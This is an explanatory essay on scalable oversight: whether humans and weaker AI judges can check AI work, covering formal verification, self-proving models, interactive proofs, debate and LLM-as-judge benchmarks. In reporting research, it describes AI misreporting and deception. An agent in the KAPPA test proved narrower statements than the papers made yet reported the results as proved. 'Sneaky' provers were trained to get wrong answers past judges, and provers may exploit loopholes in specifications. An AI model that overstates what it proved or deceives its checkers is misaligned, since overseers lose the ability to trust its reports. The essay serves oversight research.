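In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR had an AI agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to add to the project without further work. Much of it lacked adequate tests of its own or had problems with documentation, formatting or general quality.

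For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes and said whether they would accept each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided the approval rate for AI-written changes by 68%, so an approval rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

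The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't do the job or broke other code, problems that better tests might have caught. They rejected others because the code was badly written. A machine can enforce formatting rules, but to judge whether a change will make later work harder, a maintainer has to know the project and what people are likely to do with it next. The agents submitted one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainers and revise, so METR's result doesn't show that AI systems can't write acceptable code.

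### Writing the rule once

Supporters of formal checking can reply that people don't have to repeat the expert judgement for every answer. A specification is often far shorter than the solution, and once somebody has got it right, a machine can use it to check any number of attempts.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, built a benchmark of 68 open conjectures on this principle. Fifty of the formal statements came from Formal Conjectures, a library that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI system formalised the others, which came from 17 Erdős problems, and Bloom reviewed each statement. A program called Comparator checks whether a submitted proof establishes the trusted statement or its negation, so Bloom doesn't have to read the submissions to know whether a conjecture has been settled. The 50 statements from the *Annals of Mathematics* have been reusable in the same way. By 2 October 2026,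 at least five AI systems had submitted proofs, all checked against the same statements, and the best system had submitted proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems.

Reuse also gives people more chances to find mistakes. Formal Conjectures held 3,604 statements by that date, and its contributors had corrected misstatements 511 times. This is not an error rate, since a statement may need more than one correction, but it suggests that even a carefully maintained library needs continual repair. Until somebody finds a mistake, it affects everyone who uses the statement. Human programmers had screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for fairness, and developers compared their models on it for well over a year before OpenAI's audit.

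Mistakes in the rule do more harm as provers become more capable. An AI system that succeeds by proving a statement as written, whether or not it matches the intended meaning, will tend to find any loophole that makes the task easier. Problem 124 was a mild case, because the proof was short enough to make readers suspicious. A long and difficult proof of a slightly weaker theorem would give them less reason to recheck the statement.

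The reply also helps more when many answers share a rule. A library of open problems can serve every future prover, but each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts makes its own claims, and somebody has to compare each formal statement with the claim it represents. Likewise, if a customer wants an app that nobody has specified before, somebody has to compare the new specification with what she wants. Wentworth thinks a specification takes at least as much work as the code, which looks wrong for mathematics, given the ratio of 379 to 1. But mathematicians can build on a large shared library of definitions, and there is no comparable library for what a customer wants her app to do.

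It also matters who writes the formal statement to be proved. In an interactive proof, the claim is fixed before the questioning begins, and Epoch AI likewise settles each statement before a model attempts it. But in OpenAI's August release, the model that found the proofs also formalised them. A prover in that position can make its task easier by changing the statement, even without intending to deceive. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent used Lean to check statistics papers. The agent found the known errors in three published papers, but it also proved narrower statements than the papers made and reported the papers' results as proved.

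## Can AI and human judges check what they cannot solve?

"Checking" can mean two different things. In an interactive proof, the verifier follows a protocol with a proven limit on the chance of accepting a false claim. A teacher marking an essay reads it and forms a judgment, and nobody has proved how often she will be wrong. The theorems are about the first kind of checking, but the people and AI models that check AI systems' work mostly do the second.

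A person can also carry out a protocol, though less reliably than a program. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the theory assumes a verifier that performs every check exactly. Someone reviewing a language model's answer may make mistakes, but random ones do little harm if the protocol is repeated enough times. In Blum's protocol for Hamilton cycles, a cheating prover has a 50% chance of passing each round. If a human verifier overlooks one forgery in ten at random, that chance rises to 55%, but the chance of passing 30 rounds is still only about 1 in 60 million. But if she has misunderstood the instructions and always overlooks the same kind of forgery, a prover that uses only that kind will pass however many rounds there are.

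### Models that prove their answers

Suppose a language model that gets 90% of algebra questions right tells a student that the answer to a new question is 42. The 90% is an average, so the student can't tell from it whether this answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proposed self-proving models, which answer a question and then prove the answer to a verifier. The verifier is an ordinary program that people have to write and prove sound.

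They tried this with greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both without remainder, is 53. A model that gives this answer also sends the numbers 1 and −1, which tell the verifier how to make 53 from the inputs:

$$1 \times 212 + (-1) \times 159 = 53.$$

The verifier checks that 212 − 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

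Every false answer fails one of these checks, so the soundness error is zero. An answer of 106 fails because 106 does not divide 159. An answer of 1 passes both divisions, but no integer combination of 212 and 159 can equal 1, because both are multiples of 53.

The two extra numbers are usually harder to find. For 46 and 39, whose greatest common divisor is 1, they can be −11 and 13, because 46 × (−11) + 39 × 13 = 1. The standard method is an extended form of Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and records the remainders. The verifier needs only two multiplications, one addition and two divisions, however many steps the prover took.

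Amit and colleagues call the probability that a model $P$ answers a random question and convinces the verifier $V$ its verifiability:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim P(x)}\big[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions. If this probability is at least $\beta$ and a false answer gets through with probability at most $s$, the model is right at least $\beta - s$ of the time. Verifiability is an average, so the model may fail to prove some of its answers. Soundness covers every question and every prover, so a user who relies only on accepted answers has the same protection on an unusual question as on a typical one.

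The researchers trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model imitates proofs that the verifier would accept. Annotated transcript learning adds the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm to the examples. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own proofs, and training reinforces those the verifier accepts. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 new pairs.

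| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the model gave the right answer for 98.8% of the pairs but could prove it for only 60.3%. A user who accepted only proved answers would have rejected more than a third of the right ones but would never have accepted a wrong one.

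The choice of number base may help explain this gap. In ordinary decimal notation, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5. Amit and colleagues used base 210, in which the last digit also shows divisibility by 3 and 7, because earlier research had found that models learn common divisors more easily in such bases. Such shortcuts can lead a model to the right divisor, but they don't supply the two numbers it needs for the proof.

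Verifier feedback doesn't require example proofs, but it works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. It was also slow, as the single run took more than a month and four million rounds of training, compared with 100,000 rounds for transcript learning. Showing the models the steps of Euclid's algorithm was much more effective. They did more than replay those steps, since they proved answers for more pairs of numbers than the algorithm could have solved in the number of steps they were shown.

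A pocket calculator can find greatest common divisors, so nobody needs a self-proving model for this task. But the experiment shows that training can produce a prover for a protocol with a proved guarantee, a result that does not follow from IP = PSPACE. The researchers used the right answers for training and scoring, but the verifier does not use them, so it would be just as reliable on a pair of numbers that nobody had tried.

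This guarantee requires a new verifier for each task, and Amit and colleagues' methods also require a separate model for each. They report that verifier feedback has since spread to large language models, in fields including medical reasoning and robotics. But scoring answers during training doesn't give users the same guarantee. To get it, they would have to run a verifier with proved soundness on every answer they receive.

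### Verifiers that learn what to ask

For many tasks, nobody can write such a verifier. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) therefore train the verifier as well as the prover. In their main example, a powerful but untrusted AI system writes code from a description in ordinary language, and a weaker, trusted system decides whether the code matches the description. They assume that it is impractical to turn the description into a formal specification. The verifier learns from examples labelled with the correct verdict.

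Hammond and Adam-Day treat checking code as a game between a prover and a verifier. The prover's objective is to have the verifier accept all code, good or bad, while the verifier's is to accept only good code. Suppose the verifier commits to a strategy first, knowing that the prover will choose the best response, and both optimize for the worst case instead of the average. They prove that the equilibria then correspond to valid interactive proofs, if the problem has any.

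So training has the right target but may not reach it. The verifier learns from a limited number of examples, and low average error guarantees low worst-case error only under conditions that don't always hold.

In their first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points each were the same apart from their labels. The researchers chose graphs that limited how often a weak verifier working alone could be right. After learning to question a prover, verifiers recognised nearly all the matching pairs. A verifier can do this by picking a random point in one graph and asking the prover for the corresponding point in the other. When the protocol let the prover send only one message, the verifier could not ask questions and did no better than it had alone. Questioning helped most when the verifier could not do the task alone.

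The second experiment used Python programming problems with solutions written by people. For each problem, the researchers took two solutions and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, insert a subtle bug into one. The typical bug changed seven characters. The researchers trained GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier over eight rounds.

Every protocol improved at least modestly on a verifier trained to judge alone. Accuracy rose most, by around 11%, in the two protocols where the verifier questioned either one prover or two provers that couldn't communicate with each other. The researchers also repeated each conversation ten times and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols reduced this number considerably, and the one with two provers that couldn't communicate reduced it most.

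Part of the 11% may reflect a weak baseline. Training used only the conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly, which strengthened the lone verifier's early tendency to reject too many programs. When the researchers replaced some of the guesses with the right verdict, the lone verifier became much more accurate. The same change affected the protocols' average accuracy only slightly and made some of them worse.

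The count of repeated failures is also far from a test of soundness, because it involves only one trained prover and soundness must hold against every possible prover. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety and acknowledge that the training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one. In both experiments, the researchers knew the right verdicts. For example, each program with an inserted bug failed at least one of the tests that came with its problem.

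### Persuading a weaker judge

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used a similar game to make solutions easier for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), a large model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems in two roles. As a "helpful" prover it tried to write correct solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, would accept, and as a "sneaky" prover it tried to get incorrect ones accepted. The verifier learned to tell them apart, and the provers then trained against the improved verifier. According to Hammond and Adam-Day's summary, the helpful prover became more accurate over several rounds and the verifier became harder to fool.

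Kirchner and colleagues also showed the solutions to people who had little time to check them. As training went on, these people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. The game also required problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have rewarded the sneaky prover for being wrong.

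The results with people are therefore mixed. Clearly written solutions helped people when the writer was trying to be right, but the same training taught another writer to deceive them. Theory does not guarantee protection against this deception. In this game, the prover sends one message and then the verifier decides, and Hammond and Adam-Day show that an equilibrium of such a game need not be a valid proof system.

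Debate has also had mixed results with weaker judges. Its theorems assume that an honest debater can expose a lie, but a real debater may fail to do so, and a real judge may not recognise a lie even after the debater exposes it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges did better when two stronger models argued opposite sides than when a single model argued for one answer. But debate helped relatively little compared with leaving the judge to decide alone. They suggested that this might be because they had not trained the models to debate.

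Arnesen and colleagues trained language models to debate in *Training language models to win debates with self-play improves judge accuracy* (2024). The training made the judge more accurate in debates, but similar training for a single adviser did not. They tested only question answering, using questions with known answers.

Hammond and Adam-Day's code experiment also tested debate, with GPT-4o models arguing before a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini. At first, the judge was usually right when it accepted a program, but it rejected many correct ones. After the researchers changed the training, debate was particularly good at reducing the number of programs the judge got wrong every time.

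### When the judge cannot solve the problem

These experiments compare protocols, but they don't show, question by question, whether a judge can recognise right answers that it could not have produced. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals spent about an hour on each of 160 questions about business and finance, writing both the question and a full answer. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers right or wrong, counting any answer with a mistake as wrong. Five of the six models then judged the same answers.

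The researchers measured agreement between the judges and the experts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If a judge and the experts each passed half of the answers, they would agree on 50% by chance, so 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8 and 58% agreement only 0.16. For comparison, the agreement between the two NeurIPS committees that Leike mentions works out at a kappa of about 0.39.

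The table gives the results when each judge marked a single answer. It separates the questions the judge had solved from those it had failed, and shows the judge's agreement both when it had the expert's own answer for reference and when it did not.

| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, expert's answer | Failed, no reference | Failed, expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
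| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, all five judges did little better than chance on questions they had failed. Their scores in that column are uncertain by up to 0.14 in either direction, so the differences between judges mean little.

The same judges marked answers to these questions far better once they had the expert's answer, so their difficulty came mainly from not knowing the right answer, rather than from the questions being harder to mark. A judge's own answer was no substitute for the expert's. When GPT-4o had to pick the right answer out of two and used its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had solved and 0.16 on those it had failed.

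Krumdick and colleagues also found that a reference answer's correctness matters much more than its author. On the questions that GPT-4o had solved, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with the experts' answers and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference, and only 0.21 when people had altered the expert's answer to make it wrong. Such errors also occur in practice. MT-Bench supplied reference answers written by GPT-4, and when the researchers reviewed the 40 they were using, they found a wrong result or faulty reasoning in 15.

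A judge may not know the accounting rule that one of the finance questions depends on. In that question, a firm leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 in both March 2024 and March 2025. The task is to work out how the lease affects the firm's 2023 accounts. Because telephones count as low-value assets, the rule lets the firm spread the $21,000 total evenly over the two years. The nine months in 2023 therefore cost $7,875. The firm has paid $3,000 of this and still has to record the other $4,875 as owing.

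Anyone can check this arithmetic, but a judge who doesn't know the rule about low-value assets can't tell whether it is the right arithmetic to do. The café owner who had never heard of overheads was in the same position. The expert's answer supplies both the rule and the result, so the judge only has to compare. The judge can then check the answer without the insight needed to produce it, but only because the expert already had that insight.

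I think this is fairly strong evidence against the idea that models can generally recognise good answers that they could not produce. However, the judges only read the answers, whereas protocols such as debate are meant to give a weak judge more help. The judges are also old models, mostly from 2024, and current ones would probably solve more of these questions and judge the answers better. But even the best trusted judge would still be unable to solve some questions, and those are the ones where people most need help checking the newest models' answers.

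### Marking proofs and legal answers

An expert's answer is less useful for marking a mathematical proof, because a correct proof may use a completely different argument. The judge has to follow the reasoning, unless the proof is in a language such as Lean, which a computer can check.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) is a benchmark for AI systems that mark proofs. Its problems come from recent mathematical olympiads, and most are open-ended, with no final answer to compare. Some of the most capable models of the time wrote the solutions. The judge has to mark every step, and a step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake or relies on an earlier one.

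This rule makes a big difference to the scores. Suppose a proof has ten steps, the fourth is wrong and every later step depends on it. A judge that accepts every step is right about only the first three, so it scores 30%. If the later steps counted as correct, the same judge would score 90% despite missing the mistake that ruins the proof. The benchmark treats its annotators' marks as the right answers, so it can test a judge only on proofs that somebody has already managed to mark.

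In law, experts may disagree about the right answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested AI models on the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models' average accuracy was below 40%, and when another language model marked the answers, its marks differed substantially from those of human assessors. The marking model therefore could not replace those assessors. The study doesn't show who was right on any disputed point of law, because it used the assessors' own judgement as its standard.

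Researchers can't score a judge's accuracy without deciding which verdicts are right, so they usually choose tasks where somebody already knows the answer. Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals write questions meant to have unambiguous answers. Even so, on 14% of the answers the three markers either reached no consensus or agreed that they were not sure. The researchers left those answers out because they had no correct verdict to compare the judges' verdicts with. In work without clear criteria, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future AI system, most cases might be like that 14%, and an accuracy score from the other 86% is weak evidence of how well a judge would handle them.
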